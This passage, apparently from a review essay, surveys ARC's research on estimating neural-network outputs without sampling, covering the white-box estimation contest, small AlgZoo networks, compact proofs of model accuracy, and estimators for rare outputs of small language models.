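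The problem in Phase 1 was how to use the remaining 98% of the budget. A sampling estimator can run the network more times, but a cumulant estimator has to track more statistics, and the known ways of doing so in these deep networks either needed too much computation or were not accurate enough.

The statistics might be enough if someone could calculate them. jamesrahenry describes a test in which another participant gave an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer, and it would have scored 0.55. Adding each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants lowered this to 0.08, better than any score left on the final public leaderboard. The test is generous, though, because errors can't build up from layer to layer when the estimator gets the true statistics at each one.

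### Sampling more cleverly

AIcrowd says that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Participants improved on ordinary sampling in several ways, which they often combined:

- They ran the network on each random input x and also on −x, so that some of the errors cancel out. The second run is partly free, because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z gives its first layer from the first run.
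- They adjusted the whole set of inputs so that its mean and covariance were exactly those of the Gaussian distribution. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that this halved the squared error at almost no cost.
- They ran a small pilot sample to find neurons that were almost always off, and skipped these in the main run.

The last of these can go wrong suddenly. In one participant's tests, described by jamesrahenry, dropping neurons active on fewer than 8 of 1,024 pilot inputs hardly changed the error, but raising the cut-off to 16 doubled it. So neurons active on only about 1% of inputs can matter a lot, even for an ordinary average.

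The most successful published approach replaced random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 points. It relies on the fact that a ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles. The average output over Gaussian inputs is therefore the average length of those inputs (about 15.98 in 256 dimensions) times the average output over inputs of length 1. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) explains this step, which leaves only the average over directions to compute.

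The way to choose directions is easiest to see in two dimensions. The average of x² over the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) is 1/2, the same as over the whole unit circle. But the average of x⁴ over these points is also 1/2, while the average over the circle is 3/8. Adding the four points halfway between them on the circle corrects this, because x⁴ is 1/4 at each new point, which brings the average over all eight to 3/8.

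The eight points come from two sets of axes, with every axis in one set at the same angle to every axis in the other. In 256 dimensions there are 129 such sets, and taking both directions along each axis gives 129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048 points. The average over these points is exact for every polynomial of degree five or less. A ReLU network isn't a polynomial, so some error remains.

skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, ran every network on all these points. With ordinary arithmetic, this took 98.9% of the budget. The participant then switched to the Strassen–Winograd method of multiplying matrices, which divides each matrix into four blocks and needs seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. Applying this five times over takes 7⁵ = 16,807 multiplications of small blocks instead of 8⁵ = 32,768. The result is the same apart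 from rounding, and the cost fell to 64% of the budget.

The entry scored 1.55, about four times better than random sampling. Most of the gain, a factor of about 2.7, came from the points, and the rest from arithmetic that used less compute.

At least four teams built the full set of points. jamesrahenry reports that one team has a computer-checked proof that the set is nearly optimal. According to the proof, in an idealised, infinitely wide network, no other fixed set of the same size without negative weights could reduce the expected error by more than about 0.02%.

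### Combining points with cumulants

Some participants used mechanistic calculations to correct a sample. Team Puffi did this in a second entry, which worked as follows:

1. Run the network on the 66,048 points and record the average activations in layer 9 and in the last layer.
2. Estimate the averages in layer 9 separately, with a cumulant method that includes 90 fitted constants.
3. Treat the difference between the two estimates for layer 9 as an error in the sample.
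4. Work out how this error would affect the last layer, and subtract three quarters of the effect.

The correction reduced the squared error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks. The entry scored 0.91, so nearly all its advantage over random sampling came from the points and from arithmetic that used less compute.

| Phase 1 method | Score (× 10⁻⁷) | Compared with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
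| Covariance propagation | 66.2 | 10 times worse |
| Covariance propagation × 0.992 | 24.5 | 3.8 times worse |
| Pepper's learned estimator | 19.5 | 3 times worse |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic entry | 16.5 | 2.6 times worse |
| Random sampling | 6.47 | |
| skye_nygaard, chosen points | 1.55 | 4 times better |
| Team Puffi, points with correction | 0.91 | 7 times better |
| Public leader on 18 August | 0.18 | 35 times better |

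The leader had not published a method by 18 August. Two entries with better scores than the leader's disappeared when AIcrowd recalculated the leaderboard. Participants had already argued that no legitimate method could explain those scores.

jamesrahenry speculates that the remaining leader also uses chosen points but weights them differently for each network. Another participant had shown that the right weights could reduce the error by a factor of about five, but could find them only by looking at the true answer. If the leader can find such weights honestly, the method might be much more interesting to ARC than the fixed set of points.

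### Are chosen points mechanistic?

skye_nygaard describes the switch to fixed points as a "mechanistic step". Pepper takes the opposite view of quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which also use evenly spread points, and says that they still amount to running the network many times.

Chosen points pass ARC's rough test because they involve no random sampling. But they fail the rule behind that test, because an estimator that averages 66,048 outputs relies on those outputs being representative. The theorem about polynomials makes this assumption safer, but it concerns the input distribution, and the points are the same for every network.

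The distinction matters for safety because a network that behaved dangerously only in a narrow range of directions containing none of the points would get the same estimate as a harmless network. Random sampling has the same weakness.

A win for chosen points wouldn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires a mechanistic estimator to do as well as random sampling. It would make Wu and colleagues' stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic procedure can match or beat any other procedure, harder to satisfy. In Phase 1, a mechanistic procedure would now have to beat 0.91, or perhaps 0.18, instead of 6.47.

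ARC seems to have anticipated this outcome. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC says it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants, although it would still consider a clever sampling method based on an interesting observation about structure. The prizes for the best scores, however, depend only on the score.

### Phase 2 and ARC's expectation

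For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) says the change was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. L/n is back down to 1/64, and the budget is again enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

The change also makes the chosen points much less practical, because the corresponding full set for width 1,024 has 1,050,624 points, about 16 times the number of ordinary runs the budget allows.

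*Everything we tried* describes the best documented Phase 2 entry so far, by 504aldo, who was tenth out of 139 on 10 September. The entry uses cumulant propagation with K = 3, which in Wu and colleagues' version would need 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo first rearranged the calculation to fit within half the budget. Approximating the fourth-order cumulants as well then halved the error with almost no extra computation. This approximation calculates most of the fourth-order information from the covariances, using one fitted number per layer, much as Team Puffi had done in Phase 1. Compressing the older third-order cumulants and using Strassen–Winograd multiplication reduced the computation to a quarter of the budget.

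504aldo's entry scored 0.054, where lower is better. That is more than 200 times better than random sampling, which scored about 12. Even the plain covariance example beat sampling, with a score of 3.93. A 35-fold improvement on random sampling, which the Phase 1 leader achieved, would still give a score six times worse than 504aldo's. The top entries on the leaderboard had scores about half of 504aldo's. Their methods were unpublished, but they are unlikely to rely mainly on sampling.

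An independent participant found a very large advantage at four times the greatest width Wu and colleagues had tested, which is a useful outside check on their theory. Participants also checked each other's work. One tested 504aldo's rule for fourth-order cumulants and found that it failed in deeper layers. The two had measured different quantities, but the exchange led 504aldo to correct a mislabelled result.

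On the evidence so far, whether ARC's expectation holds depends on the shape of the network. Sampling methods did best in phase 1, when the networks were deep for their width, and cumulant methods are far ahead in phase 2, where the networks are wide again. Phase 2 doesn't independently confirm the expectation, because the organisers chose its network shape to help cumulant methods, and Wu and colleagues had already shown that these methods do well on networks of that shape. Phase 1 was the harder test, and no published method that avoided sampling came within a factor of two of random sampling's score.

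ARC's claim was about the best *possible* algorithms, so a contest lasting a few months can't refute it. Someone may yet find a better way to handle depth. But Phase 1 had 311 entrants, many of whom used LLMs to try large numbers of ideas, which makes it less likely that ARC had overlooked an easy improvement.

### Tuning to the contest

A contest compares many methods under the same rules, which ARC could hardly have done by itself. It also encourages participants to fit their methods to those rules. For example, skye_nygaard's program returns zeros for any network that isn't 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The program also benefited from a coincidence, because the full set of points at that width only just fits into the budget.

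504aldo's entry contains constants fitted to eight networks. This is reasonable when every network comes from the same random distribution, but it relies on new networks resembling the ones already examined, which nobody could safely assume of a newly trained frontier model.

Participants could also tune their entries to the 50 public test networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (2026), a participant pointed to an entry that used the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. jamesrahenry reports that the public networks seem to have been unusually easy, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times. The final results on new networks should show how much this affected the ranking.

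Counting operations also caused problems. One participant found a type of multiplication whose additions were not counted, which roughly doubled the effective budget. The participant reported it and declared their own best score invalid. AIcrowd tightened the rules for Phase 2, and all computation now has to go through its counting software.

The published methods are also a biased sample, because participants competing for a score prize have reason to keep their methods secret. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that had beaten their own, nearly all with no explanation of how they worked. Some of these methods should become public eventually, since prize winners must release their code under an open-source licence, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*.

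## Small trained networks

Cumulant propagation drops many small terms. These terms are unlikely to add up to a significant amount when the weights are random, as they were in the contest networks. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so it can make thousands of the dropped terms add up if that lowers the training error.

ARC studies very small trained networks to find out what an estimator for trained networks would have to do. Its *AlgZoo* collection contains networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four simple algorithmic tasks. ARC argues that interpretability researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormously complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should be able to explain these networks first.

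### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has worked longest on networks that read a sequence of numbers and return the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one number at a time and keep a list h of hidden neurons. When the network reads a number x, it updates the list to

new h = ReLU(Ah + bx),

where A is a matrix of weights and b is a list of weights. It uses the same A and b at every step. After the last number, another matrix turns h into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The task is to estimate how often this answer is right when the inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers.

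RNNs are difficult even before training because they reuse their weights. ARC has no method that matches sampling on RNNs with random weights, and it expects them to be much harder than random MLPs because interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance in RNNs. The AlgZoo networks are also trained, which adds to the difficulty.

### Ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest number is just the smaller one. ARC has also built a perfect version by hand, which is easier to follow than the trained one. Call the hidden neurons p and q. After the first number, x₀, they are

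p = ReLU(x₀), q = ReLU(−x₀),

so p − q is always x₀. After the second number, x₁, they become

p = ReLU(x₁ − x₀), q = ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

The score for the first position is p − q, which is now x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. For the sequence 3, 5, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network works in roughly the same way, but its weights are slightly off. In each linear region of the plane of possible inputs (x₀, x₁), the second score minus the first has the form

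a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the region. The network is right if this is negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger.

There are six regions. In four of them, ARC can show that the sign is always right just by checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are almost equal, to within about one part in 2,048. There the network changes its answer along the line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁ instead of x₀ = x₁, and it is wrong in the thin wedge between the two lines. Each wedge has an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian, and there is one on either side of the origin. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is about

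(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π = 1/12,900.

ARC rounds this to 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate it measured. The calculation takes a few operations, while random sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

This is also the network for which ARC counted about 40 bits of surprise:

- 10 bits for the signs of the ten parameters
- 4 bits for whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size
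- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy regions
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each because 2,048 is 2¹¹

The explanation leaves almost no surprise, since the calculation is practically exact. More than half of the bits come from the near-equalities. ARC thinks training probably had to select for these, because a larger gap between a₀ and a₁ would have caused more mistakes. It therefore considers 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of optimization, and is fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands this network.

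### Checking every region

This analysis was close to brute force, as ARC acknowledges, because it examined the linear regions one at a time. That quickly becomes impractical for larger networks. Each hidden neuron is either on or off at each step, and each combination of these states has its own linear formula. The ten-parameter network has two neurons and two steps, so there are at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations, of which only a few occur. With four neurons and three steps, the limit is 4,096. With 16 neurons and ten steps, it is 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. Most of these combinations never occur, but the number that do still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

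A region-by-region explanation then fails on both of ARC's scores. A network with 432 parameters, stored at 32 bits each, contains 13,824 bits. Even at one bit per region, an explanation that covers more than about 14,000 regions has more surprise than training could account for. Checking the regions is also too slow. If each check takes about as long as running the network once, an estimator limited to the time of 10,000 runs can check only about 10,000 regions.

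ARC's next example network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. It has only 32 parameters, but ARC already considers pure brute force inadequate for it. Instead, ARC looked for approximate symmetries in the weights, which let one check replace several. It derived two estimates of the network's accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. On noisy copies of the network, ARC's method roughly matched random sampling. ARC also used what it had learned to build a network by hand that is 99.99% accurate. ARC believes it more or less fully understands the trained network, although it is less sure than it is about the smaller one.

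### The 432-parameter network

The network that ARC has not yet solved has 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions to check, so ARC looked for neurons that compute something recognisable.

Two of them, numbers 2 and 4, depend almost entirely on each other and on the input. When the network reads a number x, they change to approximately

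new N₂ = N₂ + N₄

new N₄ = ReLU(x − N₂ − N₄).

Suppose the sequence begins 2, 5, 3. The pair (N₂, N₄) is then (0, 2), (2, 3) and (5, 0). The sum of the two neurons is 2, then 5, then 5 again, which is the largest number so far. (If all the numbers so far are negative, the sum is zero.)

Other neurons use this pair. Neuron 7 is approximately ReLU(N₂ + N₄ − x), the amount by which the latest number falls short of the running maximum. Neurons 6 and 1 are similar, but neuron 6's maximum leaves out the number just before the latest one, and neuron 1's leaves out the number before that. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for this task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

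ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. But the handmade network needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network must be doing something else as well. ARC can explain five of the trained network's neurons. Most of the other eleven have dense connections to the rest, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade network. ARC's descriptions are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons.

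ARC has a plausible account of how the network gets many of its answers right, but the account doesn't predict an accuracy of 95.3% rather than 90% or 99%. Estimating the accuracy requires knowing how often the network is wrong, and the mistakes presumably come from the parts that ARC hasn't explained. Many interpretability studies would have ended with the five neurons and looked like a success. ARC counts this result as a failure because it requires a numerical estimate of the accuracy.

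### An open challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of compute. The accuracy is easy to estimate by sampling. A run takes roughly 6,000 arithmetic operations, so 100 runs take about 600,000 and give the accuracy to within about two percentage points. With 10,000 runs, the typical error is about 0.2 points. ARC would still consider it a major research breakthrough if a mechanistic method matched sampling on this network or on most of the larger ones in AlgZoo. It has published five more networks with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, and says a good method should work on those too.

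At least two readers tried in the comments on ARC's post. One found that the values of four neurons are close to a linear function of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and the time since the largest arrived. The reader added that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

Keane found that the network becomes 100% accurate if all the inputs except the two largest are set to zero. Removing almost any neuron made accuracy much worse, which suggests that an explanation of the network has to include the eleven difficult neurons. The network also appears to encode its answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

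In later discussion, someone asked whether this could be turned into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations between neurons from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step after one of the two large numbers arrives, and found that this pattern is quite stable. Once the pattern is fixed, all the remaining steps are linear and combine into a single matrix. Each pair of positions that the two numbers can occupy has one such matrix, which leaves 90 cases to consider instead of an enormous number of regions.

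This looks like the most promising attempt so far, but it seems to leave out the hard part. The calculation uses only two numbers, and the network makes no mistakes on sequences with only two non-zero numbers. Its wrong answers, 4.7% of the total, occur when the other eight numbers interfere, so an estimate of its accuracy has to account for that interference. Keane wasn't sure that the result was what ARC had asked for, and nobody in the discussion reported an estimate that matches sampling.

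ARC regards its work on these three networks as a warm-up. It ultimately wants an algorithm that finds the structure by itself, so even a successful analysis by hand would only partly satisfy it. For the 432-parameter network, ARC expects that such an algorithm would have to combine features like the running maximum with the use of symmetries that worked on the 32-parameter network.

### Training one layer out of two

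The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also started from a random network and trained as little of it as possible. It studied an MLP with a very wide hidden layer and a single output. The weights into the hidden layer are random, and only the output weights, v, are trained. The aim is to match sampling for every possible v, including the worst one, on average over the random first layer.

Let f(x) be the weighted sum that reaches the output neuron. The neuron applies an activation function to f(x), so the estimator needs the distribution of f(x), not just its mean.

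If v were random too, f(x) would be close to Gaussian, and a few low-order cumulants would describe it well. But with trained weights, a wide enough hidden layer can approximate almost any smooth function. Suppose that training makes f(x) equal to x₁x₂, the product of two of the inputs. All its odd cumulants are zero, but those of order 2, 4, 6 and 8 are

1, 6, 120 and 5,040.

A series expansion divides the cumulant of order k by k!, but the resulting terms are still 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8. They shrink so slowly that there is no obvious place to cut off the series. Cumulant propagation relies on the low-order cumulants being the largest, and ARC doesn't expect it to work here.

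ARC's alternative is to describe f itself. It approximates f by a polynomial, written in terms of Hermite polynomials, and supplies the coefficients as advice. The coefficients of degree d fill a d-dimensional table, which ARC denotes by the Hebrew letter ש (shin). The cumulants of f follow from these tables.

The simplest case has only terms of degree two, so that f is a sum of products Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, minus its mean. The advice is then an ordinary symmetric matrix A, and for k of at least 2 the cumulant of order k is

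2ᵏ⁻¹ × (k − 1)! × trace(Aᵏ),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For x₁x₂, the matrix has 1/2 in its two off-diagonal entries and zeros on the diagonal, and the formula gives exactly the cumulants above. Four numbers are therefore enough to determine all the cumulants, including the very high ones that cumulant propagation would have dropped.

The advice can also be no longer than a constant multiple of the list of trained weights. A table of degree d has n^d entries, where n is the number of inputs, so a network with 10 inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons has room for tables up to about degree four. ARC says the tables it needs will fit as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples its method is compared against. It also believes an algorithm could learn them in parallel with training. However, the tables' coefficients depend on the random first layer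 as well as on v. The main version of the matching sampling principle requires the advice to be fixed before the random part is drawn, so these tables are advice in a looser sense.

ARC hasn't found an efficient way to compute the cumulants from the tables. The formula above links k copies of A in a ring. Tables of higher degree can be linked in many more ways, and each cumulant becomes an infinite sum over all of them. If the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For a hidden layer that is large but not vastly wider, the estimator has to identify and skip negligible terms, and ARC reports only partial progress on this.

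ARC isn't sure that a finished algorithm would be fast in practice. It would probably be complicated, which could make it slower than sampling. But it would match sampling even for the worst choice of v, so it might do much better on typical ones. The setting is also narrow, since the network has one hidden layer, one of its two weight matrices is untrained, and its inputs are Gaussian. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed MLPs with learned weights as a key open challenge.

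### Proofs instead of estimates

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a project that ARC funded, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that small trained networks are accurate. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

A proof here is a program that computes a lower bound on the accuracy from the weights, together with a mathematical argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy. The length of the proof is essentially the program's running time. The obvious program tries all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences and gives the exact accuracy, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length.

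Shorter proofs use knowledge of how the network works. These transformers have a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of the numbers in the sequence. A number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so the largest number usually dominates the average, and the network copies it to the output.

Because attention takes an average, a mixture of several smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. So it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, not counting differences in how often the third number occurs. Even shorter proofs bound the worst case for each part of the network separately, which avoids checking combinations of three numbers.

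| Proof | Estimated operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Treat parts of the network separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the network's matrices | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The next step reduces the number of operations by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points.

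How much the guarantee weakens depends on how the program combines its worst cases. Suppose one part of the network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, give or take 0.1, where y is either 0 or 10. Together, they can lower the score by at most 0.1. A program that takes the worst case of each part separately would use y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, giving a possible drop of 10.1. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this overestimate by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before they take the worst cases. Without this step, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%.

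They tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be stronger when the network's attention was closer to the simple pattern the proof assumed. This suggests grading an explanation by whether it leads to a short proof with a tight bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to do this for any explanation of a model's mechanism.

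Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs about accuracy to settle a disagreement between two published explanations of the same kind of network. These networks have one hidden layer, take two ways of rearranging five objects, and return the result of doing one after the other. They turned one of the explanations into a proof, but it could guarantee only 0% accuracy for each of the 100 networks they trained. They then combined the two explanations into a more detailed one, which guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try all 14,400 inputs.

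For about half the networks, even the new explanation gave no guarantee, and the researchers found that many of these networks lacked the structure it described. Ordinary experiments might have missed this. The researchers repeated the interventions that had supported one of the older explanations, this time on a network for which that explanation couldn't be right, and the results still supported it. A failed proof is weaker evidence, though, because, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues point out, the explanation might be partly right and the person who turned it into a proof might have been too pessimistic somewhere.

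The networks in the first compact-proofs study had no MLP layers, which are harder to summarise because they are non-linear. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to summarise them in transformers that add two numbers and return the remainder after dividing by 59. They showed that the sum over the neurons in the MLP layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. The integral is largest for the correct answer. This let them apply a standard bound on the error of such approximations, in time proportional to the number of parameters, instead of trying every pair of numbers. They counted a bound as meaningful if it showed that the error was smaller than the integral, which is a fairly weak standard.

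In all these studies, the program has to return a valid bound even if the explanation is false, whereas ARC's estimators are allowed to rely on their advice being correct. A compact proof is also compared with trying every input, while a mechanistic estimator is compared with random sampling, which takes much less compute. Ten thousand random runs would estimate the accuracy of one of Gross and colleagues' networks to within about 0.03 percentage points, but they would not prove any bound on it.

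The main obstacle to scaling up the proofs is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Parts of a trained network look like noise, and an explanation leaves them out. If nobody knows how the resulting errors combine, a proof has to allow for the worst case. A hundred independent errors of size 1 typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100, and the gap widens as errors pass through successive matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention weights separately, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

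They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up, in which case better explanations wouldn't help. One remedy they suggest is to settle for heuristic guarantees about the typical case instead of proof, and they cite Christiano and colleagues' work on the presumption of independence.

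## Rare outputs of small language models

ARC has also tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs in small trained language models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers, which had learned from web text and computer code. (This is Gabriel Wu. Wilson Wu led the later work on wide random MLPs.)

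Given a string of tokens, these models calculate a score, called a logit, for each of 48,262 possible next tokens. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output, so the output depends only on the input. The rare event is that the model outputs a particular target token.

The inputs came from eight distributions and were 21 to 34 tokens long. One distribution consists of random hexadecimal characters, another of English words in no particular order, and another of bits of Python code that always end in a colon. Apart from a few fixed tokens, each token is drawn independently of the others, so anyone can calculate the exact probability of any input.

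For ground truth, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution and counted the outputs. They chose up to 256 target tokens per model and distribution, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimator could use roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. With that many runs, plain sampling has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of producing a one-in-a-billion token at least once.

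### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the rare output more common. To correct for the change, it weights each input that produces that output by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one.

Suppose a model outputs the target only if two particular tokens appear in two particular positions, each with probability 1/1,000. The target's true probability is then one in a million. If the new distribution raises both token probabilities to 1/2, a quarter of the inputs will produce the target. Each of these inputs gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the average is 10⁻⁶, the correct value. A thousand runs give a typical error of about 5%, while plain sampling would need over 300 million runs to do as well.

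The hard part is finding a good q. Wu and Hilton tried two ways. Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) works in batches of 256 inputs:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much each possible token in each position would raise the target's logit.
2. Increase the probability of tokens that raise it, and decrease the probability of the others.
3. Draw the next batch from the new distribution, calculate an importance sampling estimate from it, and update the scores.
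4. After 256 batches, average all the estimates.

ITGIS still samples each token independently, so it can't favour combinations. For example, if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, ITGIS can't make matching pairs more common.

Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) can do this because it scores whole inputs by the target's logit. It takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time. It uses gradients to propose each change, a method adapted from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. A standard acceptance rule then makes the walk visit each input about as often as it would be drawn from q. MHIS discards the first third of each walk, and it used one and a half times the budget if the discarded part is counted.

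Both methods have to find inputs that produce the target. If they find none, they return zero. If they find only some of the ways to produce it, the estimate is usually too low.

### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or logits, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. It can therefore give a positive estimate even when none of the sampled inputs produces the target.

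The simplest version, Gaussian logit difference, records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit and treats this gap as Gaussian. But according to Hilton, Gaussians fitted to the bulk of the logits described the tails badly, and the tails determine a rare event's probability. Wu and Hilton found that splitting the activations into two parts was more useful than assuming a Gaussian, which led them to quadratic logit decomposition (QLD):

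1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs. For each one, record the 512 activations just before the last matrix, which turns them into logits.
2. Rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.
3. Find the shortest vector in this rescaled space that would make the model output the target. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the likeliest way for the target to occur.
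4. Split each recorded activation vector into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and return the fraction of combinations that would produce the target.

Step 5 gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activation vectors from 65,536 real ones. The computer doesn't have to check them individually, because for each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval. It can sort the values of a once and then quickly count how many fall in each interval.

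QLD presumes that a and b are independent. Suppose the target requires an unusually large a and an unusual b, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. The sample will contain several of each but probably no input with both. QLD can still combine them, and it estimates the target's probability at about 1 in 100 million.

QLD works best when a and b contribute about equally to the target. If the output depends only on a, the extra combinations add no information, and QLD is no better than plain sampling.

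Uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent, and then QLD's estimate will be wrong however many inputs it uses. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD far more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still performing worse than importance sampling. They conclude that the independence assumption limits its performance.

### How the methods compared

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

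p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one, so a tenfold underestimate gives the same loss for a one-in-a-billion token as for a one-in-a-million token. Underestimates give a larger loss than overestimates by the same factor. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

The averages over the eight distributions were as follows, where lower is better:

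| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess replaces plain sampling, which would return zero for nearly every target. Both kinds of method beat the constant guess, and importance sampling did best on average. QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution (Spanish words on the one-layer model).

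Squared error in the logarithm of the probability gives the same ranking on the four-layer model and is easier to interpret. By that measure, even the best method, MHIS, was typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 7 for ITGIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for the constant guess.

QLD's loss was 32% lower than the constant guess's on the one-layer model, but only 18% lower on the four-layer model. ITGIS's advantage over the constant guess also shrank, while MHIS's did not. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't take into account. The decline is discouraging for QLD, though three tiny models aren't enough to establish a trend.

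The budget also favored importance sampling more than it appears to, because ITGIS and MHIS need a new search for every target, while QLD can reuse the same 65,536 runs for all 256 targets.

### A second look at the ranking

A single estimate of zero would make the Itakura–Saito loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, leaving out the token being adjusted. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They retested the methods on the same models and distributions without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

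The raw importance sampling estimates were often zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also added their own method, which adapts multilevel splitting to the model's last activations. It starts with a population of activation vectors and keeps those that come closest to producing the target. It then copies the survivors, moves the copies at random, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round. For example, if a tenth survive each of eight rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁸.

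When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting beat every other method on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling's lead in the original experiment therefore depended partly on the adjustment.

A weakness of splitting is that it draws activations from a fitted distribution, and some of the extreme ones may not correspond to any possible text. The ground-truth probabilities are also imprecise for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token is expected to appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu find that this is small compared with the estimators' errors.

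### Failures that no search can find

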